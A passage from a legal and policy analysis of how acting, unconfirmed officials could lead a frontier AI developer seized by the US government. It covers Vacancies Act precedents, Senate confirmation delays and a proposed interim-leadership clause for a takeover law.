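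The company's chief executive would be a harder case, because the Senate would never have voted on that person for any office. Eaton was an outsider too, so a lack of government experience does not in itself disqualify someone, but the method of selection could. If the takeover law automatically made the company's chief operating officer the acting Administrator, no President or department head would have appointed that person to any office. The Congressional Research Service identifies this as a particular weakness of automatic succession, since even an inferior officer needs a valid appointment. DeMarco's case did not raise this problem, because Obama had personally designated him.

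Most of these difficulties would disappear if Congress made the Administrator an inferior officer under the Secretary of Commerce, because even Justice Thomas accepts that Congress can let the President fill such an office without Senate confirmation.

#### The stakes

A court could in principle have ordered the Treasury to return the enormous sums it received under the 2012 agreement, as the shareholders asked, but no court could retrieve model weights that an acting Administrator had given to a foreign government. It therefore seems that the Constitution should allow less time for unconfirmed control of an AI developer than of a mortgage company.

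Current doctrine gives a judge little room to consider how important an acting official's job is. In *Collins*, the Supreme Court refused to make the President's removal power depend on an agency's importance, because courts are badly placed to compare agencies. The job's importance would not matter under Gibbons's approach or a six-month rule. Only under the reasonable-time test would a court consider the nature of the job, and that factor could help either side. A challenger would argue that someone with this much power needs the Senate's approval quickly. The government would argue that a company holding dangerous technology cannot be left without a head while the Senate decides.

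## How long unconfirmed officials stay, and what difference it makes

Acting heads of cabinet departments have usually stayed for weeks or months, well within any limit a court might find in the Constitution. O'Connell (2025), in *Bureaucratic Vacancies*, counts 147 acting secretaries between January 1981 and January 2020, compared with 171 confirmed by the Senate. But acting secretaries ran departments on less than 3% of days under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama. The share rose to 10% in Trump's first term and was a little over 7% under Biden.

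Of the 77 acting secretaries who served after the Vacancies Act passed in 1998, 62 held another Senate-confirmed post, most often deputy secretary, and 15 held none. The figures since 1998 imply an average stay of about two months.

The Administrator of a new AI agency would probably rank below a cabinet secretary, and unconfirmed officials run agencies at that level for longer than they run cabinet departments. Acting administrators led the Environmental Protection Agency for 8% of George W. Bush's presidency, 5.5% of Obama's and nearly a quarter of Trump's first three years. They have led the Federal Aviation Administration for at least 16% of every administration since George H. W. Bush's.

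These figures leave out people who run an office by delegation. On 15 April 2019, confirmed officials filled 64% of 301 Senate-confirmed posts in the cabinet departments, and acting officials filled 13%. The remaining 23%, about 70 posts, had neither. O'Connell presumes that subordinates were doing most of the work of those posts under delegated authority, which would make delegation almost twice as common as acting service.

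Nobody has a complete count of these arrangements. O'Connell's 2019 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, gave examples of delegation but not a full list. The Cato Institute (2022) cites a check of agency websites in September 2020 that found 21 posts where the time limit had expired and the occupant was described on the site as "performing the duties" of the office. The true number was probably higher, because agencies often do not announce who is filling in. Most statistics on acting officials would not include a chief executive who took over the seized company by delegation in September 2027.

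### How long the Senate takes

The average wait between nomination and confirmation rose from 49 days in Reagan's first term to 161 in Trump's first and 193 under Biden, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Ready, Set...Wait* (2025). The Senate can move much faster for the most important jobs. Since 1981 it has taken an average of 25 days to confirm a cabinet secretary and 112 to confirm other nominees, according to the Partnership's *Senate Confirmations Slow to a Crawl* (2024).

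The wait for confirmation has grown again in Trump's second term. Nominees confirmed in the first 400 days of the term had waited 157 days on average, compared with 78 at the same point in his first term, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*. The 157-day average is not directly comparable with Biden's 193 days, because an average taken early in a term leaves out nominees who are still waiting.

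In September 2025 the Senate's Republican majority changed the rules so that senators can confirm a large group of nominees in a single vote. According to Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents* (2025), a contested nominee used to need about three and a half hours on the Senate floor, while a group needs about 62.5 hours regardless of its size. A group of 108 that autumn therefore took about 62.5 hours instead of 378. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Republicans Begin to Process Fifth En Bloc Batch of Trump Nominations* (2026) put the total confirmed this way at 375 after five groups, about 63% of all civilian confirmations in Trump's second term. Chastain's *Senate Republicans Race to Confirm 100 Trump Nominees* (2026) reported on 1 December that Republicans were pushing to confirm about 100 more by the end of the year.

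The new rule speeds up only the last step, the floor vote. Biden's nominees spent an average of 121 days in committee and 70 waiting for a floor vote, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Understanding Committee and Floor Delays During The Senate Confirmation Process* (2024). Removing the floor wait would have cut the total by little more than a third. The average delay in Trump's second term rose after the change, from 94 days in August 2025 to 157 in February 2026. The rule may explain part of the increase, because the first groups confirmed under it probably included people who had already waited for months.

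Group votes do not apply to Cabinet-level posts, according to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump’s second-term staffing record* (2026), but the Senate could probably use one to confirm the head of a new agency. The group it took up in July 2026 included the nominee to run FEMA and 17 ambassadors. An Administrator might therefore take office sooner, but senators would cast one vote on dozens of people, including the one about to control a frontier AI developer. The committee would still hold a hearing, where most of the vetting happens.

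If the President nominated an Administrator on 1 March 2027 and the Senate took 157 days, it would vote on 5 August. At the average under Biden, it would vote on 10 September, just before the first 210 days ran out. These averages cover only successful nominees, and about 11% of Biden's nominees failed. Still, a President who nominated someone immediately could usually expect a confirmed Administrator within seven months.

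The President might not nominate anyone, however. O'Connell reports that Bush went four years without making a nomination for 13% of vacant Senate-confirmed posts, Obama for 15% and Trump for 26%. In the first 18 months of his second term, Trump made 578 nominations, the fewest since at least the Reagan administration, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quiet Chaos*. He made only 126 of them in 2026.

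The Partnership offers two explanations. The White House had only nine people with personnel titles in July 2026, compared with 13 to 17 at the same point under the three previous administrations, so it may struggle to find and vet candidates. Trump may also prefer acting officials. He said in 2019 that they gave him "more flexibility". Congress could fund more personnel staff, but a larger office would not help if the President wanted an acting Administrator.

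### The acting heads of 2026

Three of the government's most senior offices had acting heads in July 2026, according to The BL:UF's *Three Cabinet-Level Posts Are Being Run by Officials the Senate Never Confirmed* (2026). All three had confirmed heads by the end of September.

| Office | Confirmed head left | Acting head | Senate vote on a successor | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Attorney General | Pam Bondi, 2 April | Todd Blanche | Blanche, 8 August (50–49) | 128 |
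| Secretary of Labor | Lori Chavez-DeRemer, 20 April | Keith Sonderling | Sonderling, 30 September (47–41) | 163 |
| Director of National Intelligence | Tulsi Gabbard, 19 June | Bill Pulte | Jay Clayton, 28 July (51–47) | 39 |

Blanche and Sonderling could serve as acting heads while nominated because the Senate had confirmed both as deputies more than a year before the vacancies arose. Blanche's confirmation was close, and Roll Call's *Todd Blanche confirmed by Senate as attorney general* (2026) called the process "high-drama". He might have stayed as acting attorney general even if he had lost. *Trump could keep Todd Blanche atop DOJ even if Senate confirmation stalls* (Deese, June 2026) cited a Biden-era precedent for keeping an acting head, presumably Julie Su's long service at the Labor Department.

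The intelligence post is the most encouraging case for the Senate. Trump never nominated Pulte, and he tried to delay Clayton's nomination while Pulte was in charge. The Senate confirmed Clayton a few weeks later (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as nation's intelligence director*, 2026), ending Pulte's service after less than six weeks. But the Senate could do this only because it had a nominee to confirm.

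Commerce, Defense and Energy are the departments most likely to control a seized developer. Commerce already tests AI models, Defense uses them, and Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and their supercomputers. *Trump Cabinet Firings* (Henderson, 2026) lists the Cabinet members who had left by 30 October, and none came from these departments. Their Senate-confirmed secretaries, Howard Lutnick, Pete Hegseth and Chris Wright, were still in charge.

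If a takeover law had put an AI company under a cabinet department, the official supervising it might not have stayed long. In the first 18 months of Trump's second term, 27 Senate-confirmed officials left these departments, compared with 11 in the same part of his first term and an average of about four under Bush, Obama and Biden. They had waited nearly five months for confirmation and then served for eight months on average. That average makes turnover look worse than it was, because it counts only officials who left within 18 months, and almost 89% of confirmed officials had stayed. But a President could easily need a second Administrator within two years of the seizure, and the confirmation process would then start again.

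Trump has also given some officials more than one job. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has served as acting head of the tax agency, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has served as national security adviser and acting archivist. In early 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, who runs the National Institutes of Health, also became acting director of the CDC, whose headquarters are in another state. By January 2026 Brookings had seen no public missteps from the Cabinet secretaries' double roles, but it doubted that one person could do all the work. An under secretary of commerce who also had to run a frontier AI company would have the same difficulty.

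### Whether agencies do worse without a confirmed head

Most research links long vacancies to worse performance, but it rarely shows that the vacancies are the cause. One group of researchers examined 41 government failures between 2001 and 2014 and concluded that vacancies and slow appointments had contributed to eight. Other researchers found that delays in confirming FEMA's leaders slowed work on a national disaster plan, which left officials unprepared for Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Case studies can show how a vacancy does damage, but researchers who start with failures miss the vacancies that did no harm.

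The statistical studies that O'Connell reviews also have problems. Agencies issue fewer rules when they lack confirmed leaders, though a President who wants fewer rules may leave posts empty on purpose. In a survey of federal officials during the Trump administration, those at agencies with persistent vacancies rated their agency's performance lower, and the researchers pointed to low morale and short time horizons. But vacancies may persist because good candidates avoid agencies that are already in trouble. A study of US attorneys found that turnover reduced output, measured as total prison sentences per prosecutor. That is a questionable measure of good work, and the finding concerns changes of leadership more than confirmation.

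When GAO surveyed acting inspectors general, all but one said that their temporary status had not affected their office's work, but a quarter of employees said it had done harm. Employees have less reason to judge the acting official favorably, so their answers probably deserve more weight, although most of them did not report a problem either.

Some evidence also favors temporary leaders. Career officials often know an agency better than political appointees do, and the Partnership for Public Service's *The Replacements* (2020) concluded from five case studies that some agencies work effectively under them. A study of 42 agencies found that senior employees were sometimes slightly more satisfied with their jobs when the top post was vacant. Another study found that career ambassadors have better language skills and more regional experience than political ones. But the Senate had confirmed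 every ambassador in that study, so it supports choosing experts but doesn't show whether they should skip confirmation.

A long search might also produce a better permanent head, because it gives the White House and the Senate more time to check candidates. That benefit better justifies the delay at an agency where little changes in the meantime.

The research moderately supports the view that long gaps are harmful, but it does not establish how much of the harm comes from the lack of a Senate vote. O'Connell lists this as an open question, along with whether delegation is worse than acting service. No one has studied anything much like a seized AI company, whose experienced staff would be engineers and executives who had just become federal employees.

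### Caretakers and loyalists

Critics often compare acting officials to substitute teachers, saying they lack authority, expect to leave soon and put off difficult decisions. O'Connell thinks they probably avoid big initiatives for these reasons. The Partnership for Public Service's *Updating the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* adds that even well-regarded acting officials often lack the perceived authority that a Senate vote provides. At the AI company, a cautious acting Administrator might refuse to commit to a five-year safety research program or a large data center.

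That description does not fit several of the officials most relevant to a takeover. Less than a month after Pulte became acting intelligence director, The BL:UF reported that he was firing dozens of intelligence officials. Pete Marocco cancelled most of two foundations' contracts, and Kari Lake tried to lay off hundreds of broadcasting staff. Edward DeMarco signed away the mortgage companies' future profits.

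What difference an unconfirmed official makes probably depends on why the President chose that person. Researchers tracked 402 senior posts at 41 agencies through the first year of three administrations, comparing cases where the default deputy took over with cases where the President picked someone else. Presidents picked someone else more often at agencies whose ideology they opposed, at agencies tied to their campaign priorities, and for the highest positions. These choices look much more like efforts to take control than to keep the office running until a permanent head arrives.

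A President who had just seized a frontier AI developer would care a great deal about who ran it, and a new agency would have no deputy to take over by default. So the President would probably choose the interim head for a purpose. The Senate should worry more about an acting Administrator who quickly carries out instructions that no senator has had the chance to question than about one who does too little.

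A confirmed Administrator would also depend on the President, who could fire a confirmed or acting official at will. But confirmation requires a background check, financial disclosures and a public hearing, none of which an acting official faces before starting work. It also discourages some nominations. Trump withdrew 54 in the first year of his second term, about 12% of the total, though some withdrawals had nothing to do with the Senate.

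Voters are unlikely to hold a President accountable for relying on acting officials. O'Connell describes three experiments on whether using them hurts a President's standing, and only particular scandals seemed to make people blame the White House. Senators share some of the responsibility, because they often cause vacancies by blocking nominees for political ends, according to *The Replacements*. When they do, the best argument for an acting Administrator is that the company needs someone in charge while senators bargain over something else.

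### The 210-day limit and the pace of AI

Congress set the 210-day limit on acting service in 1998 for departments whose work changes slowly. An AI developer can change a lot in that time. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It did so with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

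The change took about eight months, roughly one basic period of acting service. One benchmark is a narrow measure, and a model that solves puzzles may still be unreliable at other work. But an acting Administrator who started when the company's best model could do almost none of these tasks might leave when its newest model could do most or all of them. Rules the acting Administrator wrote in the first month about who could use the models, or which safety tests to run, might be out of date before the Senate voted on a nominee.

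To estimate roughly how many major decisions this involves, suppose the company finishes a major model every 90 days. For each one, its head must decide whether to train it, whether its safety tests are good enough, whether to release it, and whether the military may use it.

| Time under unconfirmed heads | Days | Models finished | Major decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average confirmation wait, early 2026 | 157 | 1 | 4 |
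| Basic limit with no nomination | 210 | 2 | 8 |
| Two failed nominations, each pending 200 days | 1,030 | 11 | 44 |
| Two more failed nominations under a new President | About 1,810 | 20 | 80 |

The totals are based on an assumed interval of 90 days between models, and would double if the company finished one every 45 days. And a release that customers barely noticed would matter much less than the first decision to let a model run military operations or do most of the research on its successor.

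Even the shortest period in the table is a problem for the Senate, because the acting Administrator could make one of those irreversible decisions before a nominee had a hearing. But if the acting Administrator paused a training run for 157 days until the Senate voted, rival developers could overtake the company, and its best researchers might leave. If the run continued, the confirmed Administrator would inherit a model that no Senate-confirmed Administrator had decided to build.

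## Writing interim leadership into a takeover law

Congress could prevent most of these problems in the takeover law, since a statute that creates an agency can also specify who runs it until the Senate confirms someone. Congress did this for four new bodies between 2002 and 2010, with very different results.

### Four earlier interim clauses

The Homeland Security Act, which President Bush signed on 25 November 2002, created a department with many posts to fill. The reorganization plan reprinted in the U.S. Code lists a deputy secretary, five under secretaries and up to 12 assistant secretaries, among others. For a 12-month transition period, section 551 of Title 6 of the Code let the President choose anyone already serving in a Senate-confirmed post, at any agency, to act in one of the new offices. The law took effect 60 days after Bush signed it. He did not need section 551 to fill the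 post of Secretary, because the Senate had confirmed Tom Ridge two days before the law took effect.

A takeover law could hardly include the same delay, because 60 days' notice would give anyone with access to the model weights time to copy them. The clause also has a drafting flaw. It required the President to choose the acting official during the transition period but let that person serve "until the same is filled", so someone chosen in the last week might have stayed for years.

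The 2008 law that created the Federal Housing Finance Agency gave the President no choice of interim leader. Under section 4512 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, whoever led the old mortgage regulator on the day the law took effect would act "with the full powers of" the new Director until the Senate confirmed one. That person was James Lockhart, whom the Senate had confirmed to the old job in 2006. The law had already settled who lawfully headed the agency when Lockhart put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship on 6 September 2008, 38 days after Bush signed it.

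The interim clause covered only Lockhart, which became a problem when he left in August 2009. His departure triggered the agency's permanent succession rule, which has no time limit, and Edward DeMarco served under it for more than four years. The agency ran two of the country's largest financial companies for almost five and a half years before it had a director the Senate had confirmed to that office.

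Congress used a lighter arrangement for the Treasury's bank rescue that October. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge of a new Office of Financial Stability, but let the Treasury Secretary appoint an interim one. Secretary Henry Paulson chose Neel Kashkari three days after the law passed, and Kashkari served for about seven months. The Senate confirmed a permanent head, Herbert Allison, in June 2009.

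This was legal because an assistant secretary is an inferior officer, and Congress can let a department head appoint inferior officers. But the arrangement gave the Senate little say over the rescue. Congress had expected the Treasury to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks the department announced it would buy up to $250 billion of bank shares instead. The Treasury had committed several hundred billion dollars by the time senators voted on Allison.

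#### The consumer bureau and Richard Cordray

The law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010 gave its interim head only some of the Bureau's powers. Section 5586 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code let the Treasury Secretary, then Timothy Geithner, perform the Bureau's functions under one part of the law until the Senate confirmed a director. The Congressional Research Service's *Limitations on the Secretary of the Treasury's Authority to Exercise the Powers*, from May 2011, concluded that this probably covered the powers the Bureau was taking over from older agencies, such as writing rules under 18 existing consumer laws. It probably did not cover the powers Congress had newly created, such as supervising payday lenders and mortgage brokers. The report warned that the line between the two groups of powers was not always clear and that companies might sue over it.

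Because of the restriction, the vacancy hurt President Obama and helped the Bureau's opponents. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block any director until Congress changed the Bureau's structure. Obama nominated Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, that July. In December, 53 senators voted to move to a final vote, seven short of the 60 that the Senate's rules then required.

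On 4 January 2012 Obama appointed Cordray without Senate confirmation, using the president's power to fill offices during a recess, although the Senate was holding brief sessions every three days. He appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board the same way that day. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the three board appointments were invalid because a three-day break was too short to count as a recess. The same reasoning would have applied to Cordray's appointment, but the Senate had confirmed him on 16 July 2013, before the ruling. Six weeks after his confirmation, Cordray published a notice approving everything he had done as a recess appointee.

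The Ninth Circuit accepted that approval in 2016, in the case of Chance Gordon, a lawyer the Bureau had sued in 2012 over a mortgage relief scheme. The majority reasoned that the Bureau had the power to sue in 2012 even if Cordray did not validly hold office, so a properly appointed director could approve the lawsuit later. Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented, arguing that only a validly appointed officer could have brought the case.

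Approval after the fact could repair a pending lawsuit, but not a transfer of model weights. The episode is still the best precedent for limiting an interim head's powers. Blocking a nominee has been harder since November 2013, when a simple majority became enough to bring a nomination to a final vote, so 44 senators could no longer keep the office empty by themselves.

### Choosing the interim head

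If the takeover law specifies which official becomes interim head by office, as the 2008 housing law did, employees know from the start whose orders to follow, and the President cannot pick a loyalist. But that official may be unsuitable, or the office may be empty, so the law needs to name at least one backup.

A takeover law that only names which official steps in does not stop the President from choosing someone else under the Vacancies Act. Under the housing agency's own law, the President "shall" choose one of three deputies as acting director. When the director resigned in 2019, President Trump instead used the Vacancies Act to choose Joseph Otting, who regulated national banks. The Justice Department defended the choice in *Designating an Acting Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2019), reasoning that Congress had not made the deputies the only option. It said Congress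 could have done so in the succession clause itself or by adding the director to the Vacancies Act's list of excluded offices.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *More Thoughts on the CFPB Puzzle* argued in 2017 that clauses like these seem meant to ensure that the acting head has experience in the agency. But the courts have followed the text, so drafters should write the exclusion into the law. They should also state that nobody else may act. Otherwise the Office of Legal Counsel could argue, as it did about boards, that the exclusion leaves the President free to choose anyone.

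#### Prior confirmation and the same-agency rule

Requiring the interim head to hold another Senate-confirmed post guarantees that senators have examined the person at least once, but that alone is a weak safeguard. In *Pulte's Appointment Shows Flaws in the Vacancies Act* (2026), Thomas Berry, a constitutional lawyer at the Cato Institute, counts more than 350 officials whom the President could put in any vacant office on this basis. He would limit the choice to officials from the same agency as the vacancy, but let small agencies borrow from related ones.

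Berry also thinks the Constitution may require this. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that whether officers are principal or inferior depends on who supervises them, and Berry cannot reconcile that with the 1898 decision that upheld the missionary's service in Bangkok. In his view, only people the Senate has already confirmed to a closely related job can plausibly act in a principal office, because senators could have foreseen the extra role. No court has gone this far, but a takeover law that met Berry's standard would be safer if a court did.

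Berry's same-agency rule, if applied strictly, would leave a new AI agency with nobody eligible to lead it in the interim, so the takeover law would have to rely on his exception. The Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology would be a sensible choice because that official oversees the institute where Commerce has tested AI models. Satya Thallam, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, supports Berry's rule but thinks weak enforcement is the bigger problem. That seems right for officials who overstay, but a better interim head would reduce the harm done before anyone sued.

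#### Qualifications and second jobs

Berry would also require acting officials to meet an office's statutory qualifications, which matter more for them than for nominees because the Senate does not vet them first. Representative Jamie Raskin's House bill, the *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2026), includes such a rule. As drafted in March 2026, the rule appears to cover Senate-confirmed officials brought in from other posts but not first assistants or an agency's senior employees.

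For a seized AI company, a broad requirement such as "expertise in machine learning" might disqualify the one person the law had named, or start a lawsuit over what counts as expertise. Congress would do better to choose an office whose holder is likely to be qualified anyway. A clear rule against conflicts of interest is easier to apply. The housing agency's director and deputies, for example, cannot have been, within the previous three years, executives of a company it regulates. A similar rule would stop the AI company's chief executive from becoming interim head, though the company could still employ that person under federal instructions.

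An interim head who keeps another demanding job may leave the company's old managers making the decisions. Representative Yassamin Ansari's U.S. House bill, *H.R. 7483* (2026), is meant to stop senior officials from holding two jobs at once. According to PolicyRisk's *Dual Hatting Limitation Act of 2026*, it covers officials at the top federal pay level and a few others, including anyone acting in those roles. An under secretary ranks lower, so the bill would not necessarily keep one from running the company part-time. A takeover law could require full-time service and let a deputy cover the under secretary's usual duties.

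### Deadlines for the President and the Senate

A fixed end date would keep acting service from continuing through repeated failed nominations. Raskin's bill would cut the basic limit from 210 days to 120 for the heads of cabinet departments and other agencies on an existing list. A new AI agency would not be on that list unless Congress added it. The bill would also keep the extra time for pending nominations, so the lower limit would shorten acting service by much less than it appears to.

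A takeover law's end date for acting service must also cover the days between a confirmation vote and the swearing-in, which it could do in one sentence. Jay Clayton was not sworn in as intelligence director until six days after the Senate vote, and Bill Pulte kept serving as acting director until then. *William Pulte Served Illegally as Acting Director of National Intelligence* (Berry 2026) argues that Pulte's authority ended with the vote because the nomination was no longer pending. The Senate committee's 1998 report supports this reading. However, the Eleventh Circuit has treated the 210-day period as an option separate from service while a nomination is pending, and far fewer than 210 days had passed since the vacancy arose, so the government has a better defense than Berry allows.

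The main argument against a hard end date is that a hostile Senate could wait for it to pass. Deadlines for the President and the Senate would reduce that risk, but neither is easy to enforce. A court is unlikely to order a President to nominate someone, so the law has to penalize a missed deadline, for example by removing some of the interim head's powers. A short deadline might also produce a poorly vetted nominee. Thirty days is tight, but a President who has asked Congress to seize a company can start looking for an Administrator while Congress debates the bill.

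Congress can require a Senate vote by writing a timetable into the law, as it has done for trade agreements. The committee would have a set number of days to hold a hearing, and then the nomination would go to the floor with limited debate. Senators would lose some leverage over the White House, and the Senate could still change the timetable, because each chamber controls its own rules. The law also could not treat inaction as consent, because the Constitution requires the Senate to agree.

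Other reform proposals focus more on clarity than on speed. The Partnership for Public Service wants Congress to clarify when acting officials may perform leadership duties, which it thinks would prevent violations and make acting service more transparent, but it does not propose a particular time limit. The *Federal Vacancies Guide* (2024), from the Partnership's Center for Presidential Transition, advises agencies to plan in advance who will act. Both ideas would help at an AI company, but even a clear law could let unconfirmed officials control it for years.

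Raskin's bill would also require acting officials to testify before Congress at least once every 60 days, even if they had dropped the acting title but kept doing the same work. Anne Joseph O'Connell supported an earlier version of these reforms, with small changes, in 2021 testimony published by House Oversight Democrats. The testimony rule would impose little burden, and senators could question the person running the company as well as the nominee, in a closed session if necessary.

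### Limiting what an interim head can do

An interim head could give away a company's most valuable model even in 180 days, so the law could reserve certain decisions, such as transferring weights or approving military use, for a confirmed Administrator. The consumer bureau's history suggests two precautions. Congress should list the reserved decisions individually, because Geithner's lawyers had to work out his powers from a reference to one part of a long statute. It should also reserve only decisions that can wait, so that an interim head can always pause a training run, cut off a customer or disconnect a server.

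Reserving certain decisions would achieve little if the interim head could hand the rest of the job to the chief executive indefinitely. A ban on "wholesale" delegation would prevent this in principle, but the courts are already struggling to say how much delegation is too much. A list of tasks that managers may perform would be clearer, but it would need regular updating at a fast-moving company, and managers would sometimes have to ask permission for minor things.

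The law must also specify what happens when the interim head's time runs out. The Vacancies Act leaves nobody to make urgent decisions, while the Labor Department's succession law puts no pressure on the President to nominate someone. A middle course is to have a confirmed department head run the company with reduced powers. The objection is that senators could then stop the company from developing AI by rejecting every nominee. Rejecting them now takes a majority of the Senate, and a majority that opposed the company's work could hinder it in other ways too.

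### A repaired takeover law

With these provisions, the law that the President signs on 1 March 2027 would no longer depend on the Vacancies Act:

1. The Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology runs the company full-time from the moment of signing, and testifies to Congress at least every 60 days. If no confirmed person holds that post, the confirmed Deputy Secretary of Commerce takes the job. Nobody else may act as Administrator, and the Vacancies Act does not apply.
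2. The President must nominate an Administrator within 30 days of signing, and within 30 days after a nomination fails. If the President misses a deadline, the interim head has only caretaker powers until a nomination arrives.
3. The Senate must vote within 60 days of receiving each nomination.
4. The interim head's service ends when an Administrator is sworn in, three days after the Senate confirms one, or after 180 days, whichever comes first.
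5. Only a confirmed Administrator may transfer model weights outside the company, release a model more capable than those already public, or approve military use. Nobody may delegate these decisions.
6. Managers may handle payroll, customer support, maintenance and contracts below a set value. Other decisions stay with the person in charge.
7. If there is neither an Administrator nor an interim head, the Secretary of Commerce has caretaker powers. A caretaker may keep existing services running and take protective steps, but may not start a training run or release a model.

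The 180-day limit allows two full attempts at confirmation, since 30 + 60 + 30 + 60 = 180. The table shows a bad case, in which the President waits until each deadline to act and, under the repaired law, the Senate rejects two nominees. The middle column assumes the Vacancies Act covers the new office.

| Date in 2027 | Original law | Repaired law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The President picks an acting official, whose authority is open to challenge | The under secretary takes charge |
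| 30 March | No nomination | First nomination |
| 29 May | No nomination | The Senate rejects the first nominee |
| 28 June | No nomination | Second nomination |
| 27 August | No nomination | The Senate rejects the second nominee, and interim service ends |
| 26 September | First nomination | The Secretary of Commerce is caretaker |
| 25 December (day 300) | The acting official still has full powers | The Secretary is still caretaker unless the Senate has confirmed a third nominee |

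Reserving some decisions for a confirmed Administrator would matter throughout the 300 days. Under the original law, an acting official could send the weights to another government in the first week. The repaired law would prohibit anyone from doing so until the Senate had confirmed an Administrator. The limit on delegation would matter most after 26 September if the President had nominated nobody, because the chief executive might otherwise take over then.

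The repaired law would slow the company down only if confirmation went badly. If the company finishes a major model every 90 days, the first would be ready on 29 May, the last day for the Senate to vote on the first nominee. A confirmed Administrator could then decide promptly whether to release it. If the Senate rejected that nominee, the model could wait another three months, and after a second rejection all new training runs would stop. These delays would put the company at a real disadvantage if rivals kept going.

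#### An emergency with nobody in charge

Suppose that under the original law the President nominates nobody, and the last acting Administrator leaves on 26 September without delegating any powers. On 10 October, security staff see an intruder copying the weights. The fastest response is to disconnect the servers, which would also cut off every customer, and under the company's rules only the Administrator can order that. The President could choose an acting official again after submitting a nomination, but this would take even a well-prepared White House hours, and the intruder might finish copying the weights in less than half an hour.

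The staff would probably disconnect the servers anyway and argue about their authority later. But a company should not have to rely on its employees' willingness to break its rules, especially when the government has recently replaced their bosses. Under the repaired law, the Secretary of Commerce could give the order at once. Congress could go further and let the security staff on duty disconnect the servers themselves, as long as they told the Secretary immediately.

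An emergency that called for using a model would be harder to handle. The armed forces might want one to help stop a cyberattack on the power grid while the Senate was still considering a nominee, and the repaired law would forbid it. Congress could let the President personally approve a military use for 14 days, with notice to congressional leaders within 48 hours. A President could abuse that exception by declaring one emergency after another, so any extension should require a vote of Congress. The exception should never cover transferring the weights, because the recipient could keep a copy after the 14 days ended.
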